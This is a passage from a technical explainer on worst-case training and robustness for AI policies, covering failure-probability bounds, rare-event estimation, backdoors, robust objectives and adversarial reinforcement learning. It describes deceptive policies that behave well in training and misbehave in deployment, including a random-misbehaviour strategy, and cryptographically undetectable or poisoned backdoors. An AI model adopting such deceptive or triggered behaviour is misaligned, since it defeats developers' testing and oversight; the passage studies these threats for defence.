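Let p be the unknown probability that the policy behaves acceptably on any one step. With a uniform prior, the developer starts by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability of n acceptable steps in a row is pⁿ, so after seeing them the developer should favour values close to 1. The updated probability density is (n + 1)pⁿ. To get the probability that all m steps in use are acceptable as well, average pᵐ over that density:

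∫₀¹ (n + 1)pⁿ · pᵐ dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) = m/(n + m + 1)

This is about 0.1% with 1 billion training steps and 1 million steps in use, about 99.9% with those numbers reversed, and almost exactly 50% when they are equal. A product that makes a million decisions a day reaches a billion in less than three years, so even a very long record without failures soon stops being reassuring. Someone with good reason to trust the policy from the start would use a different prior and get a lower figure.

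The 0.1% figure also falls to about one in a million if the system can survive one failure and only a second would be disastrous.

This approach causes no interference because the developer only observes the policy. But it adds overhead, since the policy has to take far more steps before release than after it.

The independence assumption fails whenever inputs in use differ systematically from those in training. This can happen because the world changes or an attacker chooses the inputs. The policy may also detect the difference. For example, a policy that misbehaves only after a certain date can behave perfectly for any number of steps before it.

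Suppose a deceptive policy tries to misbehave in use without doing so in training, but can't tell the two apart. Its best plan is to misbehave at random at a very low rate. Hubinger finds that its chance of misbehaving in use is then m/(n + m), almost the same figure as before.

### How many queries a guarantee needs

The commenter who doubted verification also argued that a worst-case guarantee would need orders of magnitude more queries than training, and that this ratio would grow with the complexity of the environment. A query here means running the model or consulting the specification. If the commenter is right, worst-case training could fail Christiano's condition on overhead even if it caused no interference.

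Christiano replied that this isn't clear in general. Verification might add little to the compute needed for training if the task takes almost all of the network's capacity and the forbidden behaviour is easy to avoid, meaning that a random network or a slightly altered version of any given network avoids it. The commenter agreed that the objection doesn't always hold and so isn't a clear obstacle. The two disagreed about how much a slow specification matters. Christiano thought his specification would take only somewhat more compute to run than the model, and so would increase the compute needed for verification only somewhat.

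Neither of them offered measurements. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* provides some for the easier task of finding a single failure. For the humanoid, random testing needed more than 300,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing one fall, more than all of training had used. In practice, random testing took 77 hours to find a fall, while a trained adversary took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes of training. The adversary had learned from earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often and so provided more examples.

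These results support the commenter's worry about random testing, but they also show how much a good adversary can reduce the testing needed to find a failure. They don't establish what a guarantee would require, because showing that no failures remain is much harder than finding one.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Since 2024, researchers have worked on estimating how often a network fails without needing to see it fail. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) defines the task as estimating the probability that C(M(x)) = 1, where M is the network, x is an input drawn from a distribution D, and C is a test that equals 1 for bad outputs. Plain sampling doesn't work when bad outputs are rare, because a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ looks the same as 10⁻²⁰ after a million samples without a bad output.

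The alternative is to use the structure of the network. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so a developer would need about 10¹⁸ samples to see it once. Measuring the conditions separately takes about 3 million samples in total, and multiplying the three results gives the probability of the catastrophe. The multiplication is valid only because the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the probability would be one in a million.

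Rough estimates might be good enough. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that a deceptive policy will occasionally mistake training for real use and act on its intentions, and that a harmless policy is far less likely to carry out a complicated catastrophic act by accident. An estimator only has to detect that large difference.

Accurate estimates for every possible network are almost certainly infeasible, because the general problem is at least NP-hard, and computer scientists expect that no efficient method exists for such problems. The Alignment Research Center instead hopes to find estimators that can use whatever information went into training the network.

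Its simplest methods, which model a network one layer at a time, can be badly inaccurate. In one example, a network calculates the same complicated yes-or-no quantity twice and outputs 1 if the results agree. The output is always 1, but the method treats the two results as independent coin flips and estimates a probability of 50%. If 1 stood for safe behaviour, the developer would penalise a policy that never fails. A poor estimator can therefore cause interference in the same way as an overly broad pseudo-input.

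Practical results are mixed. The standard method for rare events is importance sampling, which draws more of the difficult inputs and then corrects for the oversampling. In the humanoid experiment, it took 15,000 episodes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, while plain sampling took 510,000. When the Alignment Research Center described its approach, its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling. The talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods using a network's internals do beat plain sampling.

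Importance sampling can also fail when the output is rare enough. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies outputs with probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹, and for the rarest of these, a search over inputs often finds no trigger and returns an estimate of zero. The paper instead approaches the rare event in stages. For example, the method could find the tenth of inputs that come closest to producing the bad output, then the closest tenth among inputs like those, and so on. Nine such stages reach a probability of 10⁻⁹, but no stage has to find anything rarer than one in ten.

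Theory has made more progress on simpler networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a way to estimate a network's average output without running the network. This is more accurate than sampling for wide networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder, and *Where did D go?*, a critique of this research, reports only partial progress on small ones.

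Another objection in the critique is that all these results depend on an input distribution fixed in advance. An estimate for that distribution is of little help with a trigger that appears only once the policy is in use, as in the RSA-2048 case. The researchers accept this limitation for inputs chosen by an adversary. For deceptive policies, they hope to build into the estimate all the information the policy itself has about the inputs it will receive.

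Christiano has since returned to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) as executive director, and in *Returning to ARC* he makes this agenda his main focus for six months. According to ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the plan is to build an estimator that a policy can't fool, then train the policy until its estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably small. ARC hopes the loss of competitiveness will be manageable but has not yet tried the plan on a capable policy.

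### Triggers that inspection cannot find

Cryptography limits what anyone can learn by inspecting a network. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that a malicious developer can plant a backdoor in a large class of networks. Even someone who reads every weight has almost no chance of telling the backdoored network from one without a backdoor. The holder of a secret key can take any input and find a very different one that the network treats as nearly the same. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can find such inputs in a practical amount of time.

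A developer who trains a policy honestly doesn't face that attack, but someone may have tampered with the training data. Kaneko (2026) proves a more encouraging result for this case in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Suppose an attacker teaches a network to recognise a secret trigger using 10,000 labelled examples. A defender with 10,000 examples of the same kind can repeat the training and get a network that also recognises the trigger. An attacker therefore can't poison the data to install a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn.

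Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret key was simple, but both stayed at chance when the key was chosen to make the trigger hard to learn.

The result covers only triggers that enter through the labels of training examples. Kaneko contrasts it with a 2025 result by Christiano and colleagues, which showed that an attacker who chooses the network's function directly can create backdoors that no efficient defence can detect. The defender also needs labelled examples of the trigger, which usually come from deliberate attacks on the system or from past incidents. The defender would have no such examples for a policy triggered by the factors of RSA-2048.

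## Ways of combining the average-case and worst-case objectives

A developer who can find a policy's failures, or estimate how likely they are, still has to decide how much ordinary performance to give up to avoid them. The training objective, the formula that training tries to maximise, largely determines this tradeoff. Researchers have proposed several objectives, which can lead to very different choices from the same set of policies.

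Suppose a developer has four policies to choose from. Ordinary inputs occur with probability 0.9999 and rare inputs with probability 0.0001.

| Policy | Return on ordinary inputs | Return on rare inputs | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −1,000 | 9.899 |
| B | 9 | 2 | 8.9993 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 9.8 | −5 | 9.7985 |

V(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π on inputs of kind θ, here either ordinary or rare. J(π) is the policy's average return, and W(π) is its worst-case return. Standard training maximises J(π) and so leads to A.

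### The maximin objective

The maximin objective ignores the average and maximises the worst-case return:

maximise over π: min over θ of V(π, θ)

The worst-case objective leads to policy C, which never earns less than 3 points. C earns 6 points less than B on almost every input and 1 point more on one input in 10,000. Xu and Mannor warn in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* that worst-case analysis can produce policies that are mediocre under all conditions. They add that the result depends heavily on which conditions designers count as possible, which designers often decide by an ad hoc rule.

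Adding a third kind of input on which every policy earns −2,000 shows this dependence. All four policies then have the same worst-case return, so the maximin objective gives no reason to prefer C, or even to avoid A.

Ties also cause problems in milder cases. Suppose the developer finds a policy C′ that earns 8 on ordinary inputs and 3 on rare ones. C′ and C have the same worst-case return, so the maximin objective ranks them equally, even though C earns 5 points less on every ordinary input.

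Pareto optimality describes this kind of waste. One policy Pareto dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no available policy dominates it, and weakly Pareto optimal if no available policy beats it in every environment. C is only weakly Pareto optimal when C′ is available.

In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) proves that if the set of achievable returns is compact (closed and bounded), every maximin policy over a finite set of environments is weakly Pareto optimal, and at least one is Pareto optimal. Every maximin policy is weakly Pareto optimal because a policy that beat it in every environment would also have a higher worst return, which is impossible. A maximin policy with the largest total return across environments is Pareto optimal because any policy that dominated it would also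 be maximin and have a larger total.

The notes also give an example of a wasteful maximin policy. An agent chooses between two actions each period, and each period of delay halves what it earns. In the first environment, action 1 ends the task with a return of 1 and action 2 only uses up time. In the second, action 2 ends the task with a return of 4 and action 1 only uses up time. An agent that tries action 1 and then action 2 earns 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second. An agent that tries action 1 twice before action 2 earns 1 in both. No policy can earn more than 1 in the first environment, so both policies are maximin, even though repeating action 1 gains nothing in either environment.

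A developer can avoid this by breaking ties in favour of the policy with the higher average. Tie-breaking doesn't help with the original four policies, because none of them dominates another. Each is best for someone, depending on how much they care about the rare inputs.

### Adding a weight for the worst case

A developer who cares about both measures can add them together:

maximise over π: J(π) + λW(π)

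The weight λ is how many points of average return the developer would give up for one extra point of worst-case return. The best choice is A when λ is zero, and it changes to D at about 0.0001, to B at about 0.114 and to C at about 6.

Moving from A to D lowers the average return by 0.1 points and raises the worst case by 995. Moving from D to B lowers the average by 0.8 and raises the worst case by 7, and moving from B to C lowers the average by 6 and raises the worst case by 1. A small weight on the worst case therefore achieves nearly all the safety available here, while a large one mostly lowers the average.

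A designer who can compute the whole trade-off curve doesn't have to guess the weight in advance. Xu and Mannor show that when the rewards are uncertain but the effects of actions are known, varying the weight produces every efficient combination of worst-case return and nominal return, which is the return if the designer's best guess is right. In their example, a manager decides when to replace a machine that is wearing out. Switching from the policy with the lowest nominal cost to the one with the lowest worst-case cost raises the nominal cost from about 16.8 to 18.8 and lowers the worst-case cost from about 29.3 to 25.7, and the manager can also choose a point in between.

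Weighted sums can miss reasonable compromises when the choice of policies is limited. Suppose a policy E earns 5.9 on ordinary inputs and 2.4 on rare ones. None of the other four policies dominates it, but for every λ either B or C has a higher weighted sum. Grand-Clément proves that this can't happen if the set of achievable returns is convex, which roughly means that the developer can also use any mixture of two policies. Tossing a coin between B and C before each episode gives an average return of about 6 and an expected return of 2.5 on rare inputs, both higher than E's.

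If the effects of actions are also uncertain, the best policy for a weighted sum may need to use the agent's history as well as its current state. Xu and Mannor give an example in which an agent can reach the same state by two routes. The first route leads there only if the designer's best guess was wrong, so the agent should then choose the safer action. The second leads there even if the guess was right, and the riskier action is then better. A policy based only on the current state can't distinguish these cases.

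### Setting a limit on the worst case

Instead of weighing the two measures, a developer can set a minimum d for the worst case and maximise the average among the policies that meet it:

maximise over π: J(π), subject to W(π) ≥ d

If the minimum worst-case return is −100, this objective selects policy D. A minimum of 0 selects B, a minimum of 2.5 selects C, and no policy meets a minimum of 4. The objective gives no credit for a worst case above the minimum d, so when d is −100, policy D's worst case of −5 counts the same as −99 would.

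Policies C and D both avoid the −1,000 disaster, but C loses 70% of A's average return and D loses only 1%. An experimenter who trained for the maximin objective would report a severe conflict between robustness and performance, while one who only required the policy to avoid disasters would report almost none. Much of the apparent conflict in this example therefore comes from the choice of objective, and Christiano's proposal only requires the policy to avoid disasters.

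The usual way to train under such a limit is to turn it into a weighted sum with an adjustable weight, called a Lagrange multiplier:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0: J(π) + λ(W(π) − d)

The weight λ on the worst case rises while the policy violates the limit and falls once the policy meets it. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) applies this method to policies whose observations an adversary can alter within a perturbation budget ε. It shows that existing methods, which add a robustness penalty with a fixed weight, are the special case in which λ never changes. Developers usually find that fixed weight by trying many values.

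A developer who wants no disasters has to limit every outcome rather than the expected return. W(π) is an expected return, so a policy that acts like A in 9.5% of episodes and like D in the rest meets the limit of −100 exactly. The formula selects this policy over D because its average is slightly higher, but on rare inputs the policy still causes the disaster almost one time in ten.

The weighted-sum method can also fail when the main objective is itself a worst case. With one environment, a weighted sum of reward and constraint costs is another reward, which standard methods can maximise. With several, the worst environment for the objective may differ from the worst one for the constraint, and the sum then doesn't describe any single environment. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) constructs a simple case in which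 the policy changes that improve the objective conflict with those that improve the constraint.

The developer also has to choose d, the point at which bad performance becomes catastrophic. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose two reference points in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. The baseline value is the return people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value is the return from a simple course of events unrelated to what people want, such as a world in a random state. It is typically far lower than the baseline value, because such a world lacks the benefits of past human activity.

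On this scale, performance is more catastrophic the further it falls from the baseline towards the orthogonal value. A robot that knocks over a vase falls only slightly below the baseline. If the two reference points for rare inputs were 0 and −1,200, D's −5 would be comparable to the broken vase, while A would have undone five-sixths of what people had built up. Marklund and colleagues apply the scale to an average over everything the designer is uncertain about, so using it to set a limit for one kind of input is an adaptation of their approach.

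### Subtracting the worst catastrophe

The commenter who criticised Christiano's two requirements in 2018 wrote them as a single formula:

maximise over π: E[f(x, π(x))] − max over x of c(x, π(x))

Here f measures ordinary performance on input x, and c measures how catastrophic the policy's behaviour is. Suppose f is the return, and c is 1 for any return below −100 and 0 otherwise. Then policy A's score falls from 9.899 to 8.899, and policy D has the highest score, 9.7985.

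Unlike Hubinger's penalty for pseudo-inputs, this penalty isn't multiplied by the probability of the input, so a value of 1 is enough. If the developer had instead subtracted 1 from the reward on rare inputs, A's average would have fallen by only 0.0001.

The drawback is that the penalty depends only on the worst input. A policy that causes the same catastrophe on a thousand inputs gets the same penalty as one that causes it on a single input, so fixing 999 of the thousand would not reduce the penalty.

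### Averaging over the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, define it for a random return G as

CVaR_α(G) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_β(G) dβ

where VaR_β, the value at risk, is the return that the policy falls below in a fraction β of cases. An equivalent formula is easier to calculate with:

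CVaR_α(G) = max over y of { y − (1/α) E[max(y − G, 0)] }

If the returns in the table are certain and α is 0.0002, the worst 0.02% of A's outcomes are half rare inputs and half ordinary ones, so A's CVaR is (−1,000 + 10)/2 = −495. B's CVaR is 5.5, C's is 3 and D's is 2.4, so B is the best choice.

Changing α moves the objective between the two extremes. At α = 1, it is the ordinary average, and A scores best. At α = 0.0001 or below, it depends only on the rare inputs, and C scores best. As α increases from 0.0001 to 1, the best choice changes from C to B at about 0.00012, to D at about 0.001 and to A at about 0.5.

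Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, prove that CVaR is also a worst case against a limited adversary. The adversary can change the probabilities of events but can't make any complete sequence of events more than 1/α times as likely. With α = 0.0002 that factor is 5,000, so the adversary can raise the probability of a rare input from 0.0001 to 0.5. Because the limit applies to the whole episode, the adversary could double the probability of a mishap at 12 successive steps but not at 13, since 2¹³ is more than 5,000.

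CVaR needs a lot of data. As Luo and Delage explain, the common training method runs a batch of episodes and learns only from the worst fraction α. With α = 0.0002, it would use 2 episodes out of 10,000. The policy learns nothing from its successes, and if the worst returns are all equal, it may learn nothing. In the example, about 37% of batches of 10,000 contain no rare input, and in those batches A appears to have a CVaR of 10, the best of the four.

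Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, try to make better use of scarce data with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates extreme outcomes from the pattern of less extreme bad ones. They trained policies to protect a financial position against market movements. Compared with ordinary CVaR training, their method led to similar behaviour under normal conditions and smaller losses in extreme scenarios. It should work best when small losses help predict large ones, which isn't the case for A, because its steady return of 10 can't be used to predict the −1,000.

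### Ignoring a small share of failures

Some objectives limit how often failures occur but not how bad they are. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) describes chance constraints, which require the probability of a bad outcome to stay below a limit. If the developer sets the limit at 0.001 for returns below −100, A qualifies and wins. With a limit of 0.00001, A fails and D wins. A would still meet the looser limit even if the disaster lost a million points.

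*Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (2023) notes that risk-averse models often perform poorly on average. It proposes maximising a weighted average of the worst-case expected reward and the value at risk. Like a chance constraint, the value at risk alone is unaffected by disasters rarer than the chosen level. At a level of 0.001, A's value at risk is 10, because A's disasters are rarer than that.

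Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, use a similar idea to reduce the harm that adversarial training does to an image classifier's performance on unaltered images. They require the classifier to label an image correctly under all but a fraction ρ of the possible small changes to it. They argue that adversarial training causes this harm because a few rare changes force the classifier to be too conservative. In the high-dimensional settings they analyse, their classifier performs as well on unaltered images as the best possible one. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their method beat the alternatives by six percentage points when the test required robustness to 99% of changes.

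These results suggest that a small part of the worst-case requirement can cause most of the interference. Dropping that part makes sense if the changes are random noise, but much less sense if an attacker chooses them or if the rare failure is the one the developer most wants to prevent.

### Minimax regret

Regret is the gap between what a policy earns in an environment and what the best policy for that environment would earn:

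Regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

The best policy under the minimax regret objective is the one that has the smallest maximum regret. In the example, the best available returns are 10 on ordinary inputs and 3 on rare ones.

| Policy | Regret on ordinary inputs | Regret on rare inputs | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1,003 | 1,003 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 7 | 0 | 7 |
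| D | 0.2 | 8 | 8 |

The choice is B, which is at most 1 point below the best policy on either kind of input. Adding a third kind of input on which every policy earns −2,000 wouldn't change the choice, because every policy would have zero regret there.

This makes regret useful for choosing training environments. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that regret is low when an environment is either too easy or impossible, so an adversary that maximises regret will look for environments that are hard but solvable. According to *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), this approach guarantees a policy that can solve every solvable environment if the rewards meet certain conditions and training reaches an equilibrium, where neither the policy nor the adversary can improve by changing alone.

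Regret is a poor measure of danger, though. Marklund and colleagues point out that distance from the optimum doesn't distinguish beneficial results from harmful ones. A policy that earns 1,000 where 10,000 was possible has a regret of 9,000, far more than A's, even though it has done no harm.

The result can also depend on policies that nobody would use. If the developer adds to the comparison a policy that earns −50 on ordinary inputs and 12 on rare ones, the best return on rare inputs becomes 12. B's largest regret then rises to 10 and C's to 9, so the developer would switch from B to C, even though the added policy does terribly on 9,999 inputs out of 10,000.

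### Regret and unintended goals

Minimax regret is directly relevant to goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy competently pursues an unintended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies a simulated mouse that should find cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so going to the corner works almost as well as going to the cheese.

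The first theorem concerns training for a high average return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training may stop at any policy whose average return is within 0.01 of the best. If the cheese is away from the corner in at most 1% of training mazes, a mouse that always heads for the corner has an average return at most 0.01 below the best, so training may stop at that policy. If the cheese is usually elsewhere after deployment, the mouse will then go to the wrong place in most mazes.

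Their second theorem shows that a policy within 0.01 of the lowest possible maximum regret is also within 0.01 of the best expected return on every mixture of mazes. This holds because the policy can see which maze it is in, so some policy is best in every maze and has no regret. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in any maze where doing so loses a lot of reward, and the adversary will pick those mazes. The theorem assumes that the developer can train on such mazes and that the reward is correct there, so it does not cover inputs that nobody can construct during training.

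The researchers tested this in three kinds of maze, varying the share of training levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. Ordinary training on random levels failed in two mazes until that share reached about 10%, and in the third it needed about 1%. In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%. The strongest method created new levels by editing earlier ones and used exact regrets. It worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share they tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

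Exact regret can rarely be calculated, because that requires knowing the best possible return. The practical methods instead used the highest return the agent had ever achieved on a level. This estimate failed in the most complex maze, where the mouse had to collect keys and open chests. The mouse seldom did well by chance on the distinguishing levels, so the estimates understated its regret. In this maze, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training.

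Abdel Sadek and colleagues also show that the maximin objective can lead to the wrong goal when even the best policy does badly in some mazes. Those mazes then determine the worst-case return, so finding the cheese in the others does not increase it.

### Choosing between policies after release

All these objectives select one policy in advance. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, argue that a single maximin policy is too cautious when attacks are weak or absent. They keep several policies and shift between them according to the returns they get in use. Their regret compares the total return over T episodes with that of the best single policy in hindsight:

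Regret(T) = max over π of Σₜ [V(π, νₜ) − V(πₜ, νₜ)]

where πₜ is the policy used in episode t and νₜ is the attacker it faces.

Provably, no algorithm can efficiently keep regret low against every possible attacker if the comparison includes all policies, but this is possible with a fixed set of K policies. If each episode has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the expected regret per episode over T episodes, compared with the best policy in the set, is at most 2H√(K log K / T). For five policies, this bound falls to about 1% of the maximum possible return, H, after about 320,000 episodes.

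The method keeps its set of policies small by leaving out any policy that some mixture of the others can match or beat against every attacker. In the four-policy example, this rule would keep all four, including A. The method starts by choosing among its policies at random, so it would use A in about a quarter of the early episodes and could cause the disaster before learning to avoid it. The method is therefore suited to cases where the system can recover from its losses.

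## How a policy and value function are trained against an adversary

In robust reinforcement learning, the adversary's objective is to lower the agent's return. It usually controls how the environment responds to the agent's actions or distorts what the agent observes.

### Adversaries that control the environment

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. It specifies the states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities (the chances of reaching each next state after each action). Developers usually estimate these probabilities from limited data. In a robust Markov decision process, they instead define an uncertainty set containing all the transition probabilities they consider plausible. For any policy the agent chooses, an imaginary opponent called nature picks the member of the set that gives the lowest return.

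Ordinary methods compute values with the Bellman update, which sets the value of a state to the highest expected sum of immediate reward and discounted next value that any action offers. The robust version adds a minimum over nature's choices:

v(s) ← max over a: min over P in 𝒫(s, a): Σ P(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)]

Here 𝒫(s, a) is the set of plausible transition probabilities after action a in state s, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

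Suppose γ is 0.9 and neither of two actions earns an immediate reward. The risky action leads to a state worth 10 with an estimated probability of 0.9, and otherwise to a state worth 0. The true probability could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.95. The safe action always leads to a state worth 7.5.

| Action | Nominal value | Robust value |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 | 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3 |
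| Safe | 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75 | 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75 |

An ordinary agent takes the risky action and a robust agent takes the safe one. If the estimate of 0.9 is right, the robust agent gives up 1.35 in value. If the true probability is 0.7, it gains 0.45. The risky action is better when the probability is above 0.75, so if more data raised the lower limit from 0.7 to 0.76, the robust agent would take the risky action too and lose nothing. Some interference therefore occurs because the developer doesn't know the true probability, and it disappears with better estimates.

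The agent applies the update to every state and repeats it until the values converge. Grand-Clément proves that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so when γ is 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the error to less than 1% of its starting size. The converged values form the worst-case value function, and the agent's policy is to choose the actions that achieve the maximum.

### Why the uncertainty set must be rectangular

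The update above lets nature choose separately for every state and action. This gives the right answer only if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that nature's choice for one state and action doesn't restrict its choices for the others, just as any permitted x in a rectangle can be paired with any permitted y.

Under a weaker form of rectangularity, nature chooses separately for each state, but the developer can link its choices for the actions within a state. The best policy may then have to be random. Suppose nature places a prize behind one of two doors. A policy that always opens the same door gets nothing in the worst case, while one that picks a door by tossing a coin wins half the time. If nature could choose separately for each door, it would leave both empty, and randomizing would not help.

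Many real uncertainties affect several states at once. Suppose a drone flies east and then returns, in a steady wind that blows either east or west. It earns 1 on each leg with the wind behind it and 0 on each leg against the wind. Ignoring discounting, it earns a total of 1 whichever way the wind blows. But the robust update picks the worst wind for each leg separately, so it values the trip at 0. An agent using this update would stay at home for a guaranteed reward of 0.5. The adversary is too powerful because it can reverse the wind between legs, and the agent loses ordinary performance by guarding against a change that can't occur.

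Dropping rectangularity makes the problem much harder. Grand-Clément shows that even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard. In the proof, only the starting state gives a reward, so the adversary does best by sending the agent through every other state once before it gets back. Deciding whether a network contains such a tour is a well-known NP-hard problem. The best policy may also need to remember the past, and which policy is best can depend on where the agent starts.

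Grand-Clément also proves that the robust update gives the right answer for every choice of rewards, starting probabilities and discount factor only if the uncertainty set, with all mixtures of its members added, is rectangular at least state by state. A developer whose uncertainties are linked across states therefore has to accept an overcautious agent or look for approximate answers.

Nature can also choose the rewards, which Grand-Clément describes as somewhat easier to handle. If each reward has its own range, nature always picks the lowest value in it, so the developer can run ordinary training with those values. This protects against modest errors in the reward function, but not against a learned reward function that badly overrates some strange outcome, unless the range for that outcome is wide enough to include its true reward.

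### Adversaries that alter observations

A robust Markov decision process is suited to uncertainty about the physical world, such as a robot's mass or the friction of a floor, but it assumes that the agent sees the true state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) studies the opposite case, where the world behaves normally but the agent's observations are wrong. For example, a car might steer into a wall because a faulty GPS reading places the car further from the wall than it is.

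In their state-adversarial setting, when the environment is in state s, the adversary shows the agent an altered observation ŝ from a permitted set B(s). The agent chooses its action based on ŝ, but the next state depends on that action and the true state s. In their experiments, the adversary can change each number in the observation by at most the perturbation budget ε.

For a fixed policy π, the worst-case value of a state satisfies

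V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s): Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σ p(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The policy depends on the false observation ŝ, while the transition probabilities p depend on the true state s. Applying this equation repeatedly gives the worst-case value of any fixed policy, but finding the best policy is harder. Zhang and colleagues prove that there may be no policy based only on the current observation that is best from every state, because improving the worst case from one state can make it worse from another.

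The obvious approach is to alter the agent's observations during training and let it learn from the resulting episodes. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, the agent often performed worse on unaltered observations without becoming reliably robust to altered ones. Researchers have since developed several alternatives.

### Limiting how much the policy reacts: SA-PPO and RADIAL

Most of these methods build on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training method. PPO estimates each action's advantage, which is how much more the action earned than the value function predicted. It then makes actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, while limiting how much each update can change the policy.

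SA-PPO, from Zhang and colleagues, adds a penalty for reacting strongly to small changes in the observation. They justify it with a bound on how much value the strongest adversary can take away:

largest loss of value from any state ≤ α × D

D is the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that an altered observation can cause, measured by total variation distance. If there are two actions and the adversary can lower the probability of braking from 0.90 to 0.85, that distance is 0.05. The constant α equals 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest possible reward.

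The bound can be very loose. With γ at 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, α is 182. If D is 0.001, the adversary can reduce the agent's return by at most 0.182, out of a possible 10. With γ at 0.99, α is about 19,800, and the maximum reduction for the same D is 19.8, out of a possible 100.

SA-PPO computes its penalty in four steps:

1. Run the policy without an adversary and record the states it visits.
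2. For each state, search within the budget for the observation that changes the policy's average action the most.
3. Square that change, scale it by the randomness in the policy's actions, and add up the results.
4. Multiply the total by a weight κ and add it to the ordinary PPO loss.

The search in step 2 can't simply follow the gradient from the true observation, because the change in action and its gradient are both zero there. Zhang and colleagues either add random noise to the search or calculate an upper bound on the change with a refined version of the range calculation used in verification.

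SA-PPO could cause interference because a policy that always takes the same action gets no penalty. Only the ordinary loss preserves the reactions to observations that a policy needs to do well. Sometimes these reactions have to be sharp, as when a car passes the last point at which it can brake in time.

RADIAL, which Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduce in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, calculates ranges for the network's outputs and trains on the worst end of each range. Suppose a policy brakes with probability 0.7, and no altered observation within the budget can move this below 0.6 or above 0.8. If braking had an advantage of 2, PPO would start by scoring it as (0.7/0.7) × 2 = 2. RADIAL also scores it at its lowest possible probability, (0.6/0.7) × 2, or about 1.7. If braking had turned out badly, RADIAL would use the highest probability, 0.8.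 Training then raises the lowest probabilities of good actions and reduces the highest probabilities of bad ones. The total loss is a weighted average:

L = κL_ordinary + (1 − κ)L_adversarial

Some agents have no separate policy network and take the action with the highest estimated value. For these agents, RADIAL, a method by Oikarinen and colleagues, penalises overlap between the ranges that different actions' estimates could take if the observation were altered. Suppose the preferred action is worth 5, but an altered observation could lower its estimate to 4. A second action is worth 4.8 and its estimate could rise to 5.8, so the agent might well choose it by mistake, but it would lose only 0.2 in value. A third action is worth 1 and its estimate could rise to 4.5. It overlaps less with the preferred action, but choosing it would lose 4. RADIAL adds half the difference in value to each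 overlap as a safety margin, then multiplies the sum by that difference. This gives penalties of 0.38 for the second action and 10 for the third. The network's estimates can therefore still change sharply with the observation when the actions have similar values.

### Estimating the worst-case value: WocaR

*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) shows why limiting how much a policy reacts to each false observation may not be enough. In its example, an agent can take either of two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Both routes are equally good without interference, but on the dangerous one even a slight change of direction can lead the agent to the bomb. A policy that reacts very little to false observations can still end in disaster if it has chosen that route.

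Their method, WocaR, trains an extra value network Q̲ to estimate how low the return could go if the adversary kept altering observations in the future. For each recorded step from state s to state s′, the method does the following:

1. Calculate which actions an altered observation could make the policy take in s′.
2. Find the action among these with the lowest worst-case value according to Q̲.
3. Calculate the target y = r + γ min Q̲(s′, â), where â ranges over the actions from step 1.
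4. Adjust the network so that its estimate for the recorded action in s moves towards y.

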